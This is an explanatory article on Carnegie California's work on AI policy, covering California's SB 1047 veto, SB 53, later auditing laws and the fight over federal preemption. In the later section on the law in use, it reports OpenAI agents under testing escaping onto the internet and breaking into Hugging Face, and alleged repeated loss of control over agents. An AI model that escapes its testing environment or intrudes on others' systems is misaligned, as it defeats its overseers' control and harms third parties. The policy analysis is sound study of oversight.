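# Carnegie California and California's AI policy

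## What Carnegie California is and why it studies states and cities

Carnegie California is the West Coast office and research program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. The Endowment is headquartered in Washington and has centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and Singapore. Most of its scholars work on relations between national governments, including nuclear weapons, the war in Ukraine, and the rivalry between the United States and China. The Palo Alto office instead studies what states and cities do about problems that cross borders, such as climate change and migration. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of its main subjects. Most of the leading American AI developers are headquartered within an hour or so of Palo Alto, and California has written its own law for their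 most advanced models.

### How the office began

The dates given for Carnegie California's founding range from 2021 to 2023, and each has some basis. Carnegie had an earlier office in Silicon Valley, run by Charlotte Stanton, who was already working on AI. In *Joining the Partnership on AI*, Stanton (2019) explained why Carnegie was joining that alliance of technical experts and civil society groups, citing AI accidents and faked video as reasons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Charlotte Stanton* page lists her as the earlier office's first director but gives no dates for the office.

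That office had closed by September 2021, when the Carnegie Endowment (2021) named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the Supreme Court of California, as its next president. He would take over on 1 November, and one of his first initiatives would be to "reopen" a West Coast office. The 2021 date probably comes from this promise. Cuéllar was also interested in AI. He had co-written a study of how federal agencies use it, and in his letter for the Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) he listed AI governance among the subjects on which he wanted Carnegie to do more.

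Carnegie had a plan for the program in 2021 and started it in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists the Silicon Valley office as one of three new streams of work begun that year. Its scholars were already studying AI governance, climate ties between California and Asia, and the role of diaspora communities in the state's politics. Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar of Chinese technology, had hosted one of its first events. The program had no director until Carnegie introduced Ian Klaus in that role on 6 March 2023. On 21 June, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced the launch of the office in Palo Alto, with an event in San Francisco the next day.

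Klaus came to the job from city diplomacy. According to his Carnegie Endowment biography, *Ian Klaus*, he was senior adviser for global cities at the US State Department and deputy US negotiator for Habitat 3, the United Nations' 2016 conference on housing and cities. He later helped set up the Urban 20 and Urban 7, through which cities present their views to the G20 and G7 groups of large economies. He also co-led a project that condensed more than 8,000 pages from the UN's climate science panel into eighty pages for city, provincial and national officials.

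Klaus's opening essay, the Carnegie Endowment's *New Director Spotlight* (2023), made the case for California based on its size and connections. California would have the world's fourth-largest economy if it were a country, and more than a third of its workforce was born abroad. Klaus also observed that, until recently, people had more or less agreed that the state's technology and entertainment industries served democratic values, but that this agreement had collapsed. The essay did not mention AI.

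### Mandate, people and leadership

The office has since changed how it describes its work. At the launch, Carnegie listed technology governance, transpacific relationships, and the influence of subnational regions (those below the national level, such as states and cities) on climate change, migration and democracy. An older copy of the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California* page, from Cuéllar's presidency, shortened this to "technology, subnational affairs, and trans-Pacific relationships". The current page replaces "subnational affairs" with "democracy".

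Democracy was in Carnegie California's mandate from the start, as one of the fields in which regions mattered, so the change is smaller than it looks. Democracy is now the heading for the office's work on states and cities, where it tries out new democratic methods, including online public deliberation that makes some use of AI. The other research areas are technology and its political economy, ties across the Pacific, and annual statewide surveys on global affairs and on AI.

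Carnegie California's staff list has changed more than its mandate. Three of the six experts Carnegie named at the opening are still on it. Of the scholars who now do most of the AI work, only Mark Baldassare, who co-writes the surveys, was there at the start. Rachel George writes on AI and democracy, often with Klaus. Micah Weinberg works on public deliberation and on how AI could help officials make sense of what residents tell them. Scott Kohler writes on what he calls technology federalism, the tendency of American states to regulate a new technology first while Congress is slow to act. Rob Reich is a political philosopher at Stanford University. All five are nonresident scholars, meaning affiliates who usually have their main job elsewhere. Only Klaus and Marissa Jordan, the program manager, hold staff posts in the California program. The others listed are nonresident and visiting scholars,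 senior managers and people from other Carnegie programs.

Cuéllar, the office's original sponsor, is no longer Carnegie's president. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down in July and return to Stanford to lead its Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and the Knight-Hennessy Scholars Program. Carnegie listed the Palo Alto office among the achievements of his presidency but said nothing about its future. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines, US director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, as his successor from 28 September. Carnegie did not mention California in that announcement either. Klaus remains the office's director. Any effect on the office would show in budgets and hiring, and Carnegie has announced no change to either.

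Carnegie states in a notice on its publications that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own. William Burns, Cuéllar's predecessor, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) that Carnegie does not "promote an institutional policy agenda". A Carnegie paper in favor of a bill is therefore evidence of what its named authors think, and does not commit Klaus's office, let alone the Endowment, to that view.

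Carnegie has a second team that works on AI, the Technology and International Affairs Program in Washington. It got its first director, Katherine Charlet, in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). Stanton's 2019 post appeared under that program, years before Carnegie California existed. The program's staff also wrote much of Carnegie's later analysis of California's AI law, so it is easy to credit the wrong office.

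### The case for subnational diplomacy

Subnational diplomacy means states, provinces and cities dealing with foreign governments and international bodies. The fullest recent statement of the office's thinking on it is *Diplomacy in Crisis, Subnational Diplomacy Evolves* (Jordan and Klaus, 2025), an article for CIDOB, a research center in Barcelona. Jordan and Klaus argue that for most of modern history, cities mattered to foreign policy as places that hosted embassies and held people and wealth. Over the past two decades, mayors began to act abroad on their own initiative. They formed networks such as C40 Cities, which works on climate change, because they faced similar problems and could copy each other's solutions.

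National governments then took an interest. China built ties with foreign cities through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of infrastructure investment in more than 140 countries. In October 2022 the US State Department set up a Subnational Diplomacy Unit to connect American mayors and governors with foreign partners.

California and its cities have used foreign ties to work on climate, trade and transport. Governor Gavin Newsom met President Xi Jinping in China in 2023 and led a delegation on climate and trade. Fresno's mayor, Jerry Dyer, took a group to Tokyo to study high-speed rail and downtown revival, and San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, led a trade mission to South Korea. Los Angeles has agreements with Shanghai and Guangzhou on cleaner shipping routes. Jordan and Klaus quote Jon Temin and Max Bouchet, who point out that governors and mayors cannot sign treaties or send troops.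 These officials can still maintain some relationships when the party in the White House changes.

Cities lost federal support in 2025. The second Trump administration disbanded the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for much cooperation between cities, and dismantled the Subnational Diplomacy Unit. It also threatened to cut funding for cities that would not help with deportations. Cities adapted by being less public about their international work. Jordan and Klaus cite research by Kyle Jaros and Sara Newland, who found that some local officials kept dealing with China, but more quietly, when the politics looked bad but the economic case was strong. The federal government is still interested in cities because it needs their cooperation for its own projects. One example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI computing centers that the administration promoted, which began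 in Abilene, Texas.

Jordan and Klaus are defending the subject of the program they run. They report who traveled where and why, but give no figures for what the trips achieved. They acknowledge that in the office's 2023 and 2024 surveys, about two-thirds of Californians answered "no" or "don't know" when asked whether they supported state and local dealings with foreign leaders. They propose involving residents earlier, and point to Engaged California, the state's new experiment with online deliberation, as a model.

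A harder problem is that a state can act abroad only as far as the federal government allows. *California x China* (Camacho and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie paper on the state's ties with China, describes a "tug of war" over who decides how Californian institutions deal with that country. In the decade after 2008, the federal government mostly let the institutions decide. Universities could recruit as many Chinese students as they liked, and the number in the public University of California system rose from just over 4,000 in 2010 to more than 25,000 in 2019. Federal officials then began to use powers they had always had, and in 2018 the first Trump administration tightened visas for Chinese graduate students in fields it considered sensitive.

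Undergraduate numbers in the system fell by 40 percent between 2019 and 2024, even though the rules exempted undergraduates and targeted doctoral students. That was a loss of more than 7,600 students and over $380 million in potential tuition. The number of doctoral students held steady, and in computer science it rose by 43 percent between 2019 and 2023. Camacho and Sheehan think that undergraduates, whose families pay full fees and have good alternatives, responded to the pandemic and cooler relations between the two countries, while doctoral students came for research they could not easily do elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, though enrollment figures alone cannot prove it. The state government controlled neither visas nor those relations, yet California's universities relied for part of their budgets on students whom the federal government could keep out.

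### Why this makes California an actor in AI

In *Subnational Affairs*, an earlier Carnegie Endowment page, the office gave AI as an example of a field in which states and cities put new policy into practice. California is unusually well placed to influence AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. A state law can bind these companies because they are in California, and it can reach many developers elsewhere because they do business there. A legislature can set rules, whereas a governor on a trade mission can only persuade. A company that must follow those rules at home may find it simpler to follow them everywhere.

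The rules concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Legislators need a threshold that a company can check before it releases a model, and California based its threshold on computation. SB 53, the state's 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that number. Operations are easy to count, but the count is only loosely related to danger because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

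The federal government can also take this power back through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not spell out if nobody could obey both laws at once, if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or if federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules. Congress can instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. Where Congress has passed nothing on a subject, state law usually stands.

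Inside California, the governor is the obstacle. Most bills need a simple majority in each house of the legislature, 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. The governor then has twelve days to sign or veto most bills, and about a month for those that arrive at the end of the session. A bill becomes law without a signature if the governor does neither by the deadline. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, but lawmakers have not overridden one for more than four decades. In practice, anyone who still wants the policy after a veto has to return with a version the governor will sign. Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53.

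## From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Both bills required the developers of the largest AI models to write down how they would prevent a catastrophe. The main difference is that only SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year to check that developers did what they had written. Carnegie scholars commented on SB 1047, helped write the state report that shaped SB 53, and have since published advice on how to carry out SB 53.

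### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in late August. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt by further training), if they also passed a computing threshold. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for Carnegie California, pointed out that most state AI laws deal with what a system produces, such as discrimination or fake images. SB 1047 instead dealt with how companies build the system, to prevent "critical harms" such as biological weapons, mass-casualty events and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

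SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and assess each model before using or releasing it. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, keep the ability to shut down any model it controlled, and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued for damages or an injunction, but could have sought civil penalties only in limited circumstances, including actual harm to people or property. Earlier drafts would have created a state oversight division, imposed criminal penalties for perjury and set a stricter standard of "reasonable assurance".

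Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the state should regulate harmful uses of models rather than their development. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, thought it would "stifle innovation", because few people would build on an open model that its original developer might have to switch off. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that the science of AI safety was too young to support legal requirements. Anthropic gave measured support after lawmakers accepted some of its amendments, and warned that serious misuse could be one to three years away. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum" and considered it light because developers would write their own protocols.

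Kohler traced the dispute to a few underlying questions: whether frontier models can cause a catastrophe at all, whether the federal government will act in time if they can, and whether rules on misuse would work better than rules on development. He saw another question behind these that people seldom raised openly, which was whether society should accept some risk of catastrophe for the sake of AI's benefits. None of these questions was about auditing, which got little attention in 2024.

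Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), his veto message objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest might give the public a false sense of security. He supported the bill's aims and announced a new effort to design safeguards.

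Newsom signed SB 53 even though, like SB 1047, it selects models by the computation used to train them, so the objection about size cannot fully explain the veto. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more.

### Four lessons and an argument from tort law

Nine days after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, set out what they thought the next bill should keep. Their first lesson was that both camps should be candid. Both wanted innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely and how near the harms were, so Kohler and Klaus argued that opponents should say what harms they expect and supporters should say how much they are willing to slow development.

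Their second lesson was to preserve what they called SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. They argued that companies need room to experiment, but that the state should require a minimum of openness and diligence so that officials and outside researchers can see how companies manage risk. They thought voluntary promises helped but could not replace this requirement.

The third lesson came from tort law, under which people can sue those who harm them. AI developers already have a legal duty to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. Kohler and Klaus argued that SB 1047 mostly spelled out the steps needed to meet this duty. The one real addition they acknowledged was that the state could have acted against a company that refused to test its models. Without the bill, companies would decide for themselves what was careful enough, and courts would judge them only after something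 had gone wrong.

Critics of the bill replied that there was not yet a consensus on good practice in AI safety, so the bill would tie liability to "nonexistent best practices". A surgeon's care, by contrast, can be compared with what other competent surgeons do.

Tort law can handle this better than the critics suggest. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. Custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be careless. Courts sometimes treat skipping a precaution as negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

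But this test gives developers little guidance in advance about AI catastrophes. The loss L may be enormous, but experts' estimates of its probability P differ by orders of magnitude, and a developer cannot know which estimate a jury will believe. A ruling after the fact also does little good if the damage exceeds the company's assets. The lack of settled practice is therefore a reason to doubt that tort law is enough by itself, which helps the case for a statute that names specific steps.

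The objection has more force against audits, since an auditor needs something to audit against. In their fourth lesson, Kohler and Klaus suggested that independent assessors could begin by checking whether a developer's disclosures are accurate and whether its basic controls work. Standards could then develop from that experience, and courts could use them to decide what reasonable care means. For these first checks, an assessor can measure the developer against its own protocol. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, and in 2026 Krywko still found, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems were changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

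### The California Report

The effort that Newsom had announced became a working group led by Li; Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, would now help propose what should come after it. On 17 June 2025, the group published its final report for the state, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Carnegie also put on its website. Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, works in Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, and Klaus was a member of the writing group.

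The report offered principles and endorsed no bill. Most of the principles are based on the claim that the public knows too little about frontier models and that policy should fix this first. Under these principles, lawmakers should weigh benefits against material risks and use many kinds of evidence, including modeling and historical comparison, without waiting for a disaster as proof. They should also make early choices carefully, because these are hard to undo.

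Much of the support came from historical examples. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful and spent decades hiding it. Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming while the companies publicly cast doubt on it. In both industries, the people with the best evidence had a financial reason to keep quiet, and outside scrutiny could have brought the facts out sooner. Early internet engineers gave security a low priority, and later users had to deal with the consequences.

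The comparison with tobacco supports disclosure better than it supports any particular forecast about AI. Like the tobacco companies, AI companies hold information about their products that outsiders cannot get. But cigarettes were already killing people when the tobacco companies hid their findings, whereas many of the most serious AI risks were still projections in 2025.

From this, Bommasani and colleagues drew recommendations in five areas:

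- Developers should disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, test them before release, and track their effects afterward.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and lawmakers should consider covering contractors as well as employees, and dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law.
- Outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of being sued or losing their accounts, much as security researchers can report software flaws.
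- Developers should have to report serious incidents to the government, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Lawmakers should match each threshold to its purpose. Training computation was the best available measure of cost, but they should usually combine it with others. General measures of a company's size were a poor guide, since a small company can build a powerful model.

### What SB 53 requires

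Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a smaller bill. He expanded it on 9 July 2025, three weeks after the report came out. According to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

The law applies to developers of models above its computing threshold, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Late amendments created this second tier and gave smaller developers a simpler transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The revenue test departs from the report's advice about company size. It spares start-ups the heavier paperwork, but a start-up with a very dangerous model would also face only the lighter requirements.

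SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

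The law matches the report most closely on transparency. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. According to Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must also publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results before they release or modify the model. The law leaves out much of the disclosure that the report recommended on data and on effects after release.

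The legislature did less on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors or most other staff. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on older, more general employment law.

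Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The public can also file reports, as the working group had wanted. But according to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Near misses, one of the main sources of safety lessons in aviation, may therefore go unreported.

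The largest gap is in outside evaluation. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed this requirement before the final vote. Developers now have to describe how they use outside assessors and how far these assessors were involved in testing a model, but they don't have to hire any. The law also doesn't give outside researchers the legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

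The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find such failures and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also sets no level of safety that a developer must reach, so a company that writes a vague framework has less to comply with than one that writes a demanding one. Newsom conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough".

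Defenders of a narrow law worry that regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but that waiting may leave people unprotected. They argue that a disclosure law imposes little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and provides evidence for stricter rules if they turn out to be large. A narrow law also had a better chance of being signed, since the governor had already vetoed the stronger version. The argument depends on the law producing useful evidence, and an incident in 2026 tested whether it does.

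### The law in use

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a watchdog group's complaint about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied any violation. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce it.

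In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to its agents, KQED reported. State officials then said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody.

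Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. The facts support him on incident reporting, since SB 1047 would have required developers to report events that raised the risk of critical harm within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own, even if no one had been hurt. It is less clear that the bill's audits would have prevented the attack, because a yearly check can easily miss a badly secured test that runs for a few days.

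Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under two laws older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites them on its first page: the state's unfair competition statute and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition statute lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

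Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also says that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims at trial. The suit resembles what Kohler and Klaus expected without SB 1047, with companies deciding privately how much care to take and a court reviewing those decisions after the harm. The attorney general also had to use subpoenas to ask how often OpenAI had lost control, which shows how little the state could learn from routine reporting.

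By then California had begun to build a system of outside checkers. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organizations by 1 January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out audits that companies need to comply with state law. Neither law settles whether frontier developers must submit to outside checks. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained to lawmakers that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

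Certification alone will not make checkers independent. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Stan (2026) noted in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigator who depends on a company for tools and access may still reach honest conclusions, but the company can withdraw that support.

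Carnegie's fullest treatment of these problems, *Trust but Verify*, came out on 10 November. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) address the choices officials face in carrying out SB 53, such as which companies to include, how detailed a safety framework should be and how to sort incoming incident reports. They defend the law as a way of producing evidence, but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They argue that California needs more capacity for outside evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They trace the phrase "trust but verify" to the California Report, though Kohler and Klaus had used it for SB 1047 eight months before that report.

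Several people who now assess the law helped shape it. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, wrote an early Carnegie explanation of SB 53 with Alasdair Phillips-Robins, and then led the 2026 report. Cuéllar and Klaus worked on both reports, and Kohler joined them for the second. Some contributors have also moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, is at OpenAI. SB 53 regulates both companies. Michael Chen, another author, works for the emergency services office that receives the incident reports. Singer and colleagues disclose these moves and say that the contributors did the work before moving. Few people know the law as well, but readers judging whether "trust but verify" was the right approach should also consult people who did not design it.

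Newsom has meanwhile moved back toward the bill he vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations in a report on 18 November. Rob Reich, a Stanford philosopher and Carnegie California scholar, was one of four outside experts who advised on it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors, which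 SB 1047 never proposed. Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

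## State AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

Congress could override SB 53 and anything California's next governor adds to it. Whether Congress should do so depends partly on how well states regulate new technology. In *Technology Federalism*, a paper for Carnegie California, Kohler (2025) argued that states had become "regulators of first resort" for several technologies, with AI the clearest case.

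### Technology federalism

Kohler's main precedent is privacy law. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and by early 2025 nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws. Most of these laws also cover automated decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or public benefits. Companies often have to disclose that they use automated decision systems, assess their impact and let people opt out. States were therefore regulating some uses of AI before they passed laws specifically about AI.

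Republican and Democratic states then began to legislate on AI directly. In March 2024 Utah required chatbots to disclose that they are not human if a user asks, and offered companies temporary relief from some rules so that they could test products there. Florida and California required labels on certain political advertisements made with AI. Colorado went furthest with a law in May 2024 that gave companies a duty of care to prevent discrimination if their AI systems affect decisions about housing, jobs, insurance and the like.

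Colorado's bill was modeled on one by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who had convened more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to work on common rules. Maroney's bill failed in Connecticut in 2024 after industry opposition led Governor Ned Lamont to threaten a veto.

Kohler saw benefits in state action. States can act while Congress is deadlocked and try different approaches. They can also pay for research that companies have little reason to fund, as New York does with Empire AI, a $400 million computing center for local universities. But state programs may duplicate one another and are unlikely to match federal funding. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's law while warning that it could add to a thicket of inconsistent rules. Kohler called technology federalism "neither wholly good nor bad" and left open whether states could influence such a large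 industry.

### The patchwork argument

Critics of state AI laws say they create a patchwork of rules, and their case is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. Building separate versions for California and Texas would be expensive, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. Texans then bear part of the cost of a law passed by California legislators they cannot vote out.

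Compliance costs also grow with the number of states that pass laws, even if each law is sensible. Two states may require the same safety report but use different definitions, deadlines and penalties. Google can pay lawyers to reconcile them more easily than a start-up can. The most serious risks are also matters of national security. A biological attack planned with a model's help would not stop at a state line, and federal agencies have classified knowledge and technical staff that states lack. OpenAI made the national-security argument against SB 1047.

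So far, though, most state laws have been narrow. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025), an article for Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program, cites a New York University count of 107 AI laws that forty-one states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen passed laws on political advertising. Many other laws set up study groups or research programs. A company can obey all twenty-two bans on sexual images without building a separate product for each state. However, these figures predate SB 53, and the patchwork argument is strongest for laws on frontier models.

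In a second Carnegie California piece, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (July 2025), Kohler argued that states had held back mainly because they wanted to attract investment. If he is right, states are unlikely to stifle the industry, but the industry may also find them easier to pressure than the federal government. A company's threat to move jobs from Connecticut to Texas is much more credible than a threat to leave the United States. Many state legislators also work part time with few staff. The failure of Maroney's bill and the cuts to SB 53 fit this criticism.

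However, the comparison is with a federal government that has not yet passed a general AI law. Meta, Google and OpenAI all spent money and used their prestige to support a federal ban on state regulation. If they succeed in Congress, the ban will apply in every state at once.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that summer. The House version of a large tax and spending bill would have barred states from regulating AI models and automated decision systems, except through general laws that also covered AI and laws meant to spread its use. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, withdrew her support for a compromise, arguing that Congress should not block states from protecting people before it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy.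 The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Two days later, Kohler wrote that he expected the idea to return. Republican governors and the conservative House Freedom Caucus had opposed the moratorium, and he thought their opposition might deter Congress for a while. He also thought a bipartisan compromise was unlikely. But he warned that the Trump administration could try to override state laws through agency rules, and that the Justice Department might adopt OpenAI's national-security argument in court. He advised Congress to deal with safety itself if it wanted control of the subject. He also urged companies to push for matching state rules instead of fighting every bill.

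Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, an article for the Technology and International Affairs Program, asked what the states would do with their freedom. They compared three bills on frontier models: SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and a Republican bill in Michigan. All three would have made developers publish their safety plans, and none included SB 1047's liability for developers. They still differed in several ways as of July 2025:

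| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Michigan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | No reporting duty |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with "unreasonable" risk | No | Yes | No |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those spending $100 million in total on training | The same, plus $5 million on a single model |

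Phillips-Robins and Singer did not predict whether these bills would converge or create the patchwork that supporters of the moratorium feared. After Newsom signed SB 53, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's law, and signed it in December 2025. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, so a company operating in both states will face two deadlines after the same accident, though this is a much smaller nuisance than two conflicting sets of safety rules.

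### When Congress has overridden states before

In their September 2025 article, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that, with earlier technologies, Congress usually overrode state law to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a single state whose rules might spread, or to make use of federal expertise. In 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress created one federal aviation agency. In 1967 it overrode state limits on car emissions because New York and Pennsylvania were considering their own, but it let California seek a waiver because carmakers could manage two standards but not many. For nuclear power and medicines, Congress relied on agencies with a scientific staff that few states could assemble.

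In nearly all these cases, Congress replaced the state rules with a federal one. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress can bar states from legislating in a field only if the federal scheme regulates private actors. The 2025 moratorium came with no federal rules, so it departed from past practice and would probably have faced a court challenge.

Their example of a state that went too far alone is Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring producers to label genetically modified food. No other state had a labeling law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Most experts thought the food posed no extra risk, and many expected prominent labels to confuse shoppers. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, President Barack Obama signed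 a much weaker federal standard that replaced it.

From this, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that an outlier state's rule should be overridden only if it is unusual, is flawed in substance, and has a real chance of becoming the national standard. Colorado's AI law was unusual and arguably flawed, but it had not spread. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own before passing it. They concluded that Congress did not need to override state AI laws in general.

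They thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of advanced models, which companies sell nationally after spending very large sums up front. Congress could start with national security and transparency, and leave most uses of AI, such as in housing and insurance, to the states. They also warned companies that one federal regulator can slow an industry more than many state regulators can, a common complaint about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

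This history is more useful for deciding how Congress should preempt state laws than for predicting whether it will, because Fu and Phillips-Robins mostly chose cases in which Congress eventually acted. They left out privacy, where recent federal bills failed because of disagreement over preemption, even though nineteen states had passed laws and Republicans in Congress wanted a single national rule.

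### The executive order and SB 53's deference clause

Republicans tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and on 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order instead.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. Trump therefore told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state AI laws to challenge. The only state law his order named was Colorado's. Agencies were to look for ways to withhold discretionary grants, including broadband money, from states that the administration thought overregulated AI. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to write rules and guidance on disclosure and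 truthfulness that might displace state requirements, and White House staff were to draft a bill for Congress.

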